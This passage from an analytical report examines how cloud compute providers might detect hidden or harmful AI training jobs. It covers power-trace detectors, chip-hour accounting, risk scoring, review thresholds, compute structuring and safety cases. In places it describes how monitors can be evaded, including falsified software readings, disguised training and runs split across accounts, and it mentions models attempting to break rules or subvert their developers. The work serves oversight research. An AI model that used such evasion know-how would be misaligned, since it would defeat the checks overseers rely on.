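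|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings that chips report, such as power and memory use, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in all | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 chip, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
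| Kimpson | Current in the power cables, about 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours on one H200 chip, with one small model | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, and one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole data centre, 20 times a second | Simulated | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |

The method that Rahman and Tajdari tested adds almost no overhead, whereas a more detailed method they cite makes jobs take at least 13 times as long. Their classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware if it was similar to the hardware used in training. After training on one type of data-centre chip, the classifier was consistently more than 90% accurate on other types, but accuracy often fell below 50% when it had trained only on a consumer chip.

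Software delivers these readings, so whoever controls the software could falsify them. A provider can rely on them as long as the customer doesn't control the operating system. A regulator checking the provider would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem with a sensor that the checker owns and clamps around the power cables. Their classifier recognises training mainly by a brief dip in power use when the optimiser updates the parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. The dip probably occurs because the chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory. The classifier achieved its 97% on models of 4 to 21 billion parameters that were not in its training data. But all the recordings came from one chip, and a checker would have to install and guard a sensor on every chip it monitored.

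Kimpson's monitor comes closest to checking a particular declaration. It is trained only on the declared work and raises an alarm when at least three of five successive five-second windows look different from it. Testing produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little data to estimate the rate well. The result is statistically compatible with anything from one false alarm every hour and a half to one every two weeks. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, a provider with 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 an hour.

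The monitor also needs a complete recording of the declared work. When Kimpson gave it only recordings of a model generating text, it raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An operator would notice that at once. He then added idle time to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, but not to those the monitor learned from. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarm on declared work. A checker can expose this fault by deliberately running some training. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of such training, while the working one flagged all of it.

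A provider would have no recording of a customer's first job. It could use the first few minutes of the run instead, but it would have to assume that the customer was running the declared job then.

Measuring a whole data centre would take far less equipment. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links get congested. Kimpson and colleagues track the drift with a technique from sonar, which needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

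In their simulation, however, the main training run accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power. An eight-chip job would probably be undetectable in a large data centre. The method also responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. The researchers had to choose many of the values in their model of inference, and a real data centre could behave differently.

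Across the four studies, the detectors caught most disguised training, but some attempts at disguise greatly reduced the detection rate.

### Accounting for the time on the chips

Baker and colleagues consider it useful to know whether a job is training or inference, but too coarse to complete any of their checks. To find undeclared work, they also propose comparing the time that chips were busy with the time that the declared jobs should have taken:

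chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The declared operations come from the size estimate made before the run. If the chips were busy for three hours on the 19-minute customer-support job, the customer would have to explain most of that time.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret because utilisation is uncertain. The declared job would take 38 minutes at 20% utilisation and 13 minutes at 60%. If the chips were busy for 38 minutes, the customer might have written inefficient code, or might have finished the declared job in 13 minutes and used the other 25 for a hidden job with twice as much computation.

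Baker and colleagues say that measurements from outside the chip are most suitable where a small share of undeclared computing is acceptable. Accepting that share may be reasonable in a treaty about the largest models, but it is much less reassuring when the concern is small fine-tuning jobs.

### The same power draw for different purposes

All four measurement studies identify the type of job, or a departure from the declared type, but none measures purpose or harm. The bank and the fraud ring could run nearly identical fine-tuning jobs, and their chips would then draw nearly the same power. Hashes and attestation could show which dataset each used, but not what either plans to do with the model.

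The methods in the RAND paper most likely to reveal a purpose rely on people. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and interviewing staff about what their employer has declared. This could work at a large developer, where many employees may know what a model is for. OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-4, for example, names 287 contributors. It is less likely to work on a fraud ring, which might have only four members, all expecting a share of the money.

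## Combining the evidence and choosing a threshold

Before the customer-support job starts, a provider might know that the script is standard, the packages and permissions are ordinary, the examples imitate a bank's support team, and the customer described the purpose in three words. None of these facts is enough to decide on alone. The provider needs a way to combine them into one risk score, and a threshold above which a closer look is worth the money.

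### Points, classifiers and odds

The simplest method is to give each warning sign a number of points and add them up. A provider might give two points for a new account, three for a permission that the job doesn't need and five for a refusal to answer a question, and send any job with six or more to a reviewer. It can also add fixed rules, such as always sending requests for controlled virus data to a reviewer. Customers can easily understand how their score was calculated, but somebody has to guess how many points each sign deserves.

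A provider can also classify jobs using rules alone, without points. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a set of rules for recognising very large training runs. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the provider checks the total computation, the computation per second and the speed of the connections between machines against a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two as "potentially training". A job below all three counts as "non-training", even if it is a small fine-tuning job that does train a model.

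A trained classifier replaces the guesses with weights learned from past jobs with known outcomes. It can also find combinations that matter, such as a new account that asks for DNA data. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers consider the whole range of methods for recognising what a job computes, from hand-set thresholds to trained classifiers. A classifier that recognises harmful jobs is much harder to build, because a provider may know of only a handful of past examples.

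Bayesian updating starts from the base rate and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. The size of the adjustment is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among harmful jobs than among harmless ones:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the check's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. For CHABADA, the tool that compared apps with their descriptions, that is 56% divided by 16%, or 3.5.

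A list of points can give the same answer as Bayesian updating if the provider sets each sign's points to the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because adding the points is then equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A ratio of 10 is worth one point and a ratio of 100 is worth two. A job with a one-in-10,000 chance of harm starts at −4 and needs four points to reach even odds.

### The arithmetic for 100,000 jobs

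In an illustrative case, a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. Nobody knows the real proportion. An auditing agent views each job's training examples and performs as well as it did in tests by Egler and colleagues, where it detected 23.1% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. When it also had the finished model and every other tool, it detected 56.2%, but a provider could not use that version before the run.

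| | Viewing examples only | Every tool, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs flagged, of 10 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Harmless jobs flagged, of 99,990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.23% | 0.56% |

The odds formula gives the same result. The odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag from the agent that only views examples multiplies them by 23.1, which raises the chance to 0.23%. When the agent doesn't flag a job, the chance falls only from 0.010% to 0.008%, because the agent misses most harmful jobs.

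Raising the detection rate improves precision only a little. Even if the agent caught all 10 harmful jobs, just under 1% of the flagged jobs would be harmful. If it caught only 23.1% but cut its false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision would rise to 2.3%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reaches the same conclusion about software that detects computer intrusions: when intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful the software can be.

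More than 20 years later, that rate had hardly improved. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning raised false alarms on about one in 100 harmless events, and that only rare exceptions got down to one in 1,000.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for detecting attackers who use the legitimate programs already on a victim's computer, much as a fraud ring can use standard training packages. Its developers planned to study the false alarms and adjust the classifier, but got far more than they expected. They concluded that having analysts sift through the alarms was better than adjusting the classifier until it missed real attacks, but this works only for an organisation with enough analysts.

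Lie detectors have the same problem. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), they tell lies from truth at well above chance when investigators ask about a known crime, but they are too inaccurate to screen government employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives another reason, unrelated to the base rate. Screening involves no particular event, so the questions have to be general, and even the person answering may not know whether an answer is true. A compute provider is in a similar position before a run, since it is looking for signs of a harm that hasn't happened and that nobody has described.

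### When two signals overlap

A second warning sign makes a flagged job with a 0.23% chance of harm more suspicious. Suppose, using invented figures, that the billing address doesn't match the payment card in half of the harmful jobs and 5% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the mismatch is independent of the agent's flag, it raises the chance of harm to about 2.3%. Of the 1,000 harmless jobs that the agent flagged, only 50 would also have a mismatched address.

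The two signals are independent here if, among harmless jobs, those that the agent flags are no more likely than the rest to have a mismatched address, and the same is true among harmful jobs. Many pairs of signals are not independent. A content filter that reads the same training examples as the agent might also have a likelihood ratio of 10 when a provider measures it on all jobs, but both may flag a bank's collection of scam warnings. If the filter flags a quarter of the harmless jobs that the agent has already flagged, and half of the harmful ones, its ratio for those jobs is only 2. A flag from the filter then raises the chance of harm to 0.46%, rather than the 2.3% that a ratio of 10 would give.

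A provider that multiplies the ratios for overlapping signals will count the same evidence twice and become too confident. A trained classifier can learn how much two signals overlap if it has enough harmful examples. Without enough examples, a cautious provider could count only the stronger of two signals from the same source.

Requiring both signs also means missing more harmful jobs. The agent alone flags 2.3 of the 10 harmful jobs, and about half of those have a mismatched address, so a provider that acted only on jobs with both signs would catch about one of the 10.

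### A ranking is not a probability

The auditing agent's scores only rank jobs, so a score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. A probability score is calibrated if its numbers match how often harm occurs. If a provider divided every calibrated score by ten, the jobs would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but the scores would understate the risk tenfold.

A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. In the test by Egler and colleagues, 160 of the 260 audits with each set of tools were of harmful jobs. At the 1% false-positive rate, the agent with every tool flagged 90 harmful cases and one benign one, so 99% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates in the illustrative case, only 0.56% of its flags would be correct. A classifier trained on a dataset in which harmful jobs are common will overstate the risk for the same reason, unless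 someone corrects its output for the real base rate.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision and the detection rate for rare events, and measure AUROC only up to a false-positive rate that people could handle. For a provider that can review 200 of its 100,000 jobs, that rate is about 0.2%, which is too low to measure in the auditing study.

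### When a review is worth its cost

A calibrated probability lets us calculate the threshold. Let p be the chance that a job is harmful, D the loss if a harmful job runs, c the cost of a review, and r the share of harmful jobs that a reviewer would recognise and stop.

1. Without a review, the expected loss is p × D.
2. With a review, the provider pays c, and a harmful job still gets through if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × D.
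3. The review is therefore worthwhile when p × r × D is greater than c.

Reviewing a harmful job averts an average loss of r × D. If each harmful job does $62,500 of damage and reviewers stop 80% of the harmful jobs they review, the average loss averted is $50,000. If a review costs $100, the provider should review any job whose chance of harm is above 0.2% ($100 / $50,000). The jobs the agent flagged have a 0.23% chance of harm, just above this threshold. The unflagged jobs are far below it, since reviewing one would avert an average loss of about $4.

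This rule can justify reviewing jobs that are almost certainly harmless, but refusing a job is harder to justify because an honest customer loses the whole value of the work. Refusing a job with a 2.3% chance of harm makes sense only if the possible damage is more than about 43 times what the job is worth to an honest customer. Reviewing it makes sense at a much lower level of damage, provided that the review costs little and the reviewer is usually right.

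The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the bank's customers lose $62,500 to the fraud ring but the provider loses only $625 in unpaid bills, a provider that counts only its own losses will calculate a threshold of 20%. No job in the illustrative case comes close to that, so the provider would review no jobs. A regulator could change the calculation by making the provider liable for some of the damage or by setting the threshold itself.

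No threshold avoids both kinds of error. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the polygraph panel, told IT World Canada that a low threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, while a high one lets too many deceptive people pass as truthful.

### Rare, very large losses

The threshold rule works best for losses that happen often enough for people to agree on their size. It is much less helpful for a request to fine-tune a model on controlled virus data. One assessor might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and the loss at $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $1 million, which would easily justify a $100 review. Another might accept that probability but think the worst realistic outcome is a failed experiment and a police investigation costing $10 million. The expected loss would then be $10, too little to justify the review.

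Neither assessor can cite a record of past cases. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questions whether the drug-discovery result would work in practice, which is a reason to lower the probability. But people who worry about pandemics would reply that even a very low probability is enough when the loss is so large.

Some people think that a loss can be too large for this kind of calculation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi discusses the damage that OpenAI's models might do to other organisations during training. He would accept some expected damage if the company could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks unbounded damage may be very different. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, is stricter. He thinks a developer should guarantee that its training won't interfere with other people's systems at all, and that any difficulty in guaranteeing this is the developer's problem.

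OpenAI's leaders have also argued for limiting risk instead of pricing it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, than give up human control of the future.

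If a provider treated the possible loss from any job as infinite, its threshold would fall to zero and it would have to review all 100,000 jobs, at a cost of $10 million. Even the customer-support job, which uses about $8 of computing, would need a $100 review. A more practical approach is to send a few kinds of request, such as those for controlled virus data, to a reviewer every time and use the threshold rule for everything else. The two assessors may be able to agree on which requests to list without agreeing on what a pandemic would cost, because few customers make these requests and reviewing them all costs little.

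### Screening in stages

A provider can save money by running a cheap check on every job and an expensive one only on the jobs the cheap check flags. Suppose an automatic comparison of permissions, account details and declared purpose flags 80% of harmful jobs and 10% of harmless ones. These rates are optimistic. The table also assumes that an audit costs $1, as in the study by Egler and colleagues, and that the comparison is independent of the auditing agent.

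| | Agent audits every job | Agent audits only jobs that the automatic check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless jobs sent to a reviewer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful jobs sent to a reviewer | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Cost of audits and reviews | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss averted | $116,000 | $92,000 |

Reviewing a flagged job is worth the $100 it costs, but auditing every job costs more than it saves. Adding the automatic check cuts the cost by 90% but loses a fifth of the detections, because a harmful job reaches a reviewer only if both checks flag it. Each further stage saves money but could miss more harmful jobs.

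OpenAI has monitored its own models in stages while they run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes any concern to an automated investigator, which examines what the model did and escalates likely serious violations to staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers. Because the investigator relies on behaviour during a run, this doesn't show that the same stages would work before one.

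The 30-minute limit determines what happens to a job when the reviewers run out of time, which every provider with a review queue has to decide. Holding jobs until someone clears them delays honest customers when the provider has too few reviewers, but starting them automatically lets harmful jobs through whenever the queue is long. A provider could set the default by how much damage a job could do, holding one with virus data but letting a help-desk job run.

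Some flagged jobs may not need a reviewer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is too expensive when few users are hackers, while ignoring alerts makes a detector useless. It proposes policies with a waiting time instead. A compute provider could similarly wait for the customer to answer one question before deciding whether to involve a reviewer.

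The first check matters most, because the jobs it clears get no further review. Filtering by size is easy, since the provider already has the hardware request, and it suits a search for new frontier models. But if nine of the 10 harmful jobs were small fine-tuning jobs, a size filter would clear all nine before the agent or the reviewers could examine them. A provider worried about misuse should therefore check permissions, the subject of the data and the account before size.

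Seferis and Fist acknowledge this gap. They describe how cheaply someone can remove the safety training from an open model, and call it a failure scenario for methods that look for large training runs. They consider it mostly a problem for future models, reasoning that the models available when they wrote were arguably safe. The newest models they cite date from 2024, so their judgement is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

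### Linking jobs across accounts

A threshold based on size has another weakness, because a customer could divide a large training run into jobs that each fall below it. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. They argue that providers could probably detect it, under five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to run frontier training.
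- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, possibly with code numbers in place of customers' names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

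The method starts from the rules that sort jobs into training, potentially training and non-training. The provider or regulator collects the jobs that might be training and might belong together, adds up their computation, and flags the customer for inspection if the combined total or speed is too high. This requires a threshold for single jobs that is much lower than the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24, roughly what 1,024 H100s would do in a month.

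They support the method with arguments but did not test it on real or simulated jobs, so it has no measured detection rate or false-positive rate. One argument is that a customer can disguise training by adding other activity but can't remove the computation that the training needs. They also name an advance in training techniques that could defeat the method, and want governments to watch for that advance. Reuel and colleagues list resistance to this sort of evasion as an open problem, which seems a fairer description until someone runs a test.

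The fourth assumption may be the hardest to meet. Seferis and Fist say that the reporting it requires only partly exists and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Without reports from other providers, a provider can link only its own accounts.

Seferis and Fist also prefer needless inspections to missed training runs. They assume that the inspections won't cost much because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That assumption is reasonable for a few dozen customers but not for 100,000 small jobs, where a 1% false-positive rate means 1,000 needless inspections.

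Linking accounts could still help with small jobs. If the provider has already closed one account for fraud, a new account that uses the same payment card or submits a dataset with the same hash deserves a closer look. But honest customers also share cards and datasets. A university may pay for dozens of laboratories with one card, and a contractor may reuse a public dataset for every client. The provider should measure how often such links occur among harmless customers before giving them much weight.

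### A written argument instead of a number

An alternative to a score is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says the companies that build the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper leaves out companies that build products on those models, and the customer-support company is closer to that group.

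On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* explains that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. They call for people as well as AI agents to review the training data, for repeated attempts to break out of the isolated training environment, and for tamper-proof records of what the model does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of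 them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews.

The guidelines also call for dissenting views and a full account of the remaining risks, according to thezvi's outline. He thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts they would be a real safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if it is blocked.

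OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, and that these requirements slow its releases. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. A central system gives each job an identity number, checks it whenever the job requests model output, and can cut the job off within 35 seconds. If the system fails, no job gets model output.

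This condition applies to individual jobs, as a pre-run score would. But OpenAI is checking its own researchers, whose code, data and plans it can read, and it can question or dismiss anyone who misleads it. A compute provider has much less access to its customers and less power over them.

A safety case is easier to challenge than a score because a critic can dispute one claim at a time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes how Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, plans to assess four separate claims. These include that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions and that the model's reasoning would reveal any such subversion. If the evidence fails to support one claim, it is clear which safeguard to fix.

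Safety cases take a lot of work and are prone to bias. If each one took one person a week, 100,000 jobs would need about 2,000 person-years. The people who write the case also want the job to run, which is the main weakness of a declared purpose too. The vetoes, dissents and outside assessors are meant to counter this bias, but they add to the work.

A provider could use a score to choose the few jobs that need a written case. It could also write one case itself for a restricted job format and apply it to every job that fits. That case would cover the training program, the network limits and the permitted starting models, so the customer would have to justify only the data and the purpose, which the format leaves open.

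### Who pays for false alarms

In the illustrative case, the provider flags about 430 harmless jobs for every harmful one. Honest customers lose time, may have to show a reviewer their private data, and could lose business if the provider reports them to a regulator. The provider's review budget doesn't include these losses. If each delay costs an honest customer $50, the cost of a review rises from $100 to $150, and the threshold should rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. At that threshold, reviewing the flagged jobs would no longer be worthwhile.

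False alarms fall unevenly on customers because the same unusual features can trigger the same check every time. The auditing agent's high scores for the protein and Kashmiri jobs suggest that a biology laboratory or a company working in a rare language could have nearly every job stopped, while a company with ordinary English data might never notice the system. If false alarms were random, a customer who submitted 100 jobs a year would have about a 63% chance of at least one, and would probably put up with it. A provider can reduce repeated false alarms by recording why a reviewer cleared a job and not stopping similar jobs from the same customer for the same reason, as long as the data and starting model haven't changed.

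Customers need a way to appeal, just as the administrators of Python's package registry wanted one for developers. The answer has to come within hours, because an appeal that takes a month is useless for a 19-minute job. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and have the authority to release the job and correct the customer's record. If the provider was wrong, it could also refund the customer for any reserved chips that sat idle.

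The customer also needs a reason specific enough to answer. A detailed explanation might teach the fraud ring how to pass next time, but the provider can limit this risk by naming the evidence without revealing how much it counted. For example, it could tell the customer-support company only that its examples imitate a particular bank.

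## Testing a score against actual harm

A threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is based on, and to check them a provider has to learn what happened after the jobs ran.

Harm is rare, so the provider has few examples to learn from. It also comes well after the job has run. The fraud ring might train its model in March and send its first messages in June, and the bank might not notice until August. The provider doesn't see the fraud, because the ring has downloaded the model and the victims complain to their bank, which has no reason to know who rented out the chips.

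Even a confirmed fraud can be hard to trace to one job, because the fraudsters may have used one job to generate training text, another to fine-tune the model and a third, with a different provider, to run it.

If the provider refuses a job, the job has no outcome to check. The ring might have given up or gone elsewhere, and an honest customer cannot show that the model would have been harmless.

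### Outcomes that refusals hide

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when past decisions determine which cases ever get a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". The usual example is bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

A provider that ignores the missing outcomes of refused jobs can badly misjudge risk. Suppose it refuses requests for controlled virus data from everyone except a few well-known laboratories, whose jobs cause no harm. Every job in its records that used virus data was then harmless, so a classifier trained on those records could give a low risk score to an unknown user who asks for the data.

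One remedy is to run a random sample of the jobs that the provider would have refused, though nobody should try this with virus data. In the illustrative case of 100,000 jobs, the agent that views training examples flags about 1,000. If the provider let 100 of these run, the expected damage would be about $14,400, at $62,500 per harmful job. The provider would also learn little, since there is a 79% chance that none of the 100 would be harmful.

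A safer method is to have reviewers examine a random sample of all jobs, including those with low scores. This gives the provider labels for jobs that the score would have let through, though each label is only a reviewer's opinion.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to use disagreements between human decision-makers instead of a new experiment. Their method, which they call contraction and describe in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), uses the cases that a lenient decision-maker approved to compare a score with a stricter one. The decision-makers must receive comparable cases, for instance because a computer assigns them at random. In an invented example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 jobs:

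1. The strict reviewer approves 700 jobs, of which 14 turn out to be harmful.
2. The lenient reviewer approves 900, so the provider learns the outcomes of 900 comparable jobs.
3. The provider uses the score to remove the 200 riskiest of those 900, which leaves 700.
4. If only 10 of the remaining 700 were harmful, the score did better than the strict reviewer while approving the same number of jobs.

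In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this idea to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce released defendants' crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

Contraction can't assess the 100 jobs that even the lenient reviewer refused. It also needs more harmful jobs than a compute provider is likely to have. At a 0.23% chance of harm, 1,000 flagged jobs would include two or three harmful ones, so any difference between the score and a reviewer could easily be luck.

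Another approach is to give extra weight to approved jobs that resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if reviewers refuse every job of a certain kind, there are no approved jobs of that kind to give more weight to.

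De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing labels with expert judgments, in cases where the experts consistently agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that this assumes any case the experts consistently rejected would have turned out badly. Any prejudice the experts share therefore enters the data. If they all distrusted datasets in Kashmiri, the score would rate jobs using those datasets as riskier.

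A provider can also report precision as a range instead of a single figure. Suppose it approves 900 of 1,000 flagged jobs, refuses the other 100, and finds that two of the approved jobs were harmful. Precision is 0.2% if all the refused jobs were harmless and 10.2% if all were harmful. If the provider assumes that refused jobs were at most five times as likely to be harmful as approved ones, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

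*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives methods for calculating such ranges when decision-makers relied on information missing from the records. A provider needs stronger assumptions to get a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of approval. A provider that always refuses certain requests violates the second assumption.

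### How many jobs a test needs

Even a provider that could see every outcome would need a great many outcomes to test its score. Suppose one job in 10,000 is harmful, the agent detects 23.1% of harmful jobs, and the provider wants at least half of its flags to be right. In 100,000 jobs, the agent would catch about 2.3 of the 10 harmful ones, so it could flag no more than about 2.3 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate would have to be at most about 0.0023%, more than 400 times lower than the 1% in the test by Egler and colleagues.

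The rule of three gives the number of jobs needed to demonstrate such a low rate. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The number is 3 because a rare event expected three times has about a 5% chance of not happening at all. Setting 3/n to 2.3 in 100,000 gives an n of about 130,000, so the agent would have to score about 130,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm.

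If the score raised a single false alarm, the provider would need to test it on about 205,000 jobs. A score that only just met the standard would usually fail a test on 130,000 jobs, because it would average three false alarms. To have an 80% chance of raising none in that test, a score would need a true false-alarm rate of about one in 580,000 jobs.

Measuring false alarms is still the easier task. Nearly all jobs are harmless, so the provider only has to investigate the ones that the score flags. To measure the detection rate it needs harmful jobs, including those that the score missed. For a detection rate d and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence, the number of harmful jobs is:

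n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / m²

For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96 in the worst case, when d is 50%, and 68 if d is close to 23.1%. If one job in 10,000 is harmful, a provider would receive 96 harmful jobs among 960,000, which would take nearly ten years at 100,000 jobs a year. Reviewing all 960,000 jobs at $100 each would cost $96 million.

Repeating the test on the same few jobs, as Egler and colleagues did, is no substitute for 96 different ones.

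### Security scores that met real outcomes

Some of the best examples of risk scores that researchers have compared with later events come from software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its designers did not intend it to predict attacks, but the US government advised organisations to use it when deciding which flaws to fix first.

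Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared 49,599 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use. Of the flaws that attackers used, 79% scored 6 or more, but so did 56% of the others. Attackers had used about 3.6% of the flaws that scored 6 or more, compared with 2.6% of all flaws, so choosing flaws by their score was only slightly better than choosing at random.

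The two groups of flaws might have differed in other ways, so Allodi and Massacci used a case-control study, a method from medicine that starts with people who have a disease and compares them with similar people who don't. They drew samples of flaws whose potential damage resembled that of the flaws in Symantec's records. In the sample from the national database, attackers had used 5% of the flaws with scores of 6 or more and 1.4% of those with lower scores. Flaws with high scores were therefore more likely to be used, but 95% of them were false alarms.

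Evidence of what criminals were doing was far more useful. Attackers had used about 76% of the flaws in attack software sold on the black market, compared with 2.1% of the flaws listed only in the national database. The 76% comes from about 100 flaws, and Symantec would have missed many attacks aimed at a single company. Still, a compute provider might learn more from a criminal forum that recommends its service than from its customers' scripts. The journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), presents the method as a way to measure how much an organisation reduces its risk by acting on a warning sign.

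Later data on CVSS showed similar results. In *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, Roytman and Jacobs (2019) reported that a threshold of 7 had a precision of about 5% to 7% and a detection rate of about 45% to 65%.

Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). The latest version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws.

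Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks flaws that attackers use above the rest. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025, probably because attackers used about 2.5% of the flaws. That share would be 250 times the base rate in the illustrative case for compute jobs. Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells services based on it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

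EPSS is also much easier to test than a score for compute jobs. Its developers can check each forecast after 30 days, and *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month. The same flaw exists on many computers, so after one company repairs its copy, developers can still see whether attackers use the flaw elsewhere. If a provider refuses a compute job, the job may never run anywhere else, and then no one can observe whether it would have caused harm.

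The outcome data for EPSS has gaps too. The developers have no record of an attack unless one of the companies that supply the data, such as F5 Labs, notices it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has criticised the process as opaque and warned that companies could stop donating the data. A provider's score would have the same weakness if it relied on reports from banks or the police.

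A third security score, OpenSSF Scorecard, was a poor predictor of reported vulnerabilities. It rates open-source software projects from 0 to 10 on security practices, such as whether a second programmer reviews each change. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) used these ratings to predict how many vulnerabilities people had reported in packages from two large registries. The paper's models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and packages with better overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

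Projects with good practices probably have more known vulnerabilities because people examine popular, well-run projects more closely, not because the practices cause flaws. Similarly, a compute customer that keeps careful records and reports its own mistakes could appear more dangerous than one that hides them.

### Stand-ins for harm

Because confirmed cases of harm are rare, a provider would probably test its score against proxy labels, which are measurable stand-ins for harm. The delays in the table are rough judgements.

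| Proxy label | Typical delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer judges the job harmful | Days | The reviewer may miss the same things as the score |
| The finished model fails a safety test | Hours after training | Nobody may ever use the model, or it may do harm that the test doesn't cover |
| The provider closes the account for breaking its rules | Weeks or months | Many violations, such as cryptocurrency mining, have nothing to do with a harmful model |
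| The card's owner disputes the payment | Months | The customer cheated the provider, but the job itself may have been harmless |
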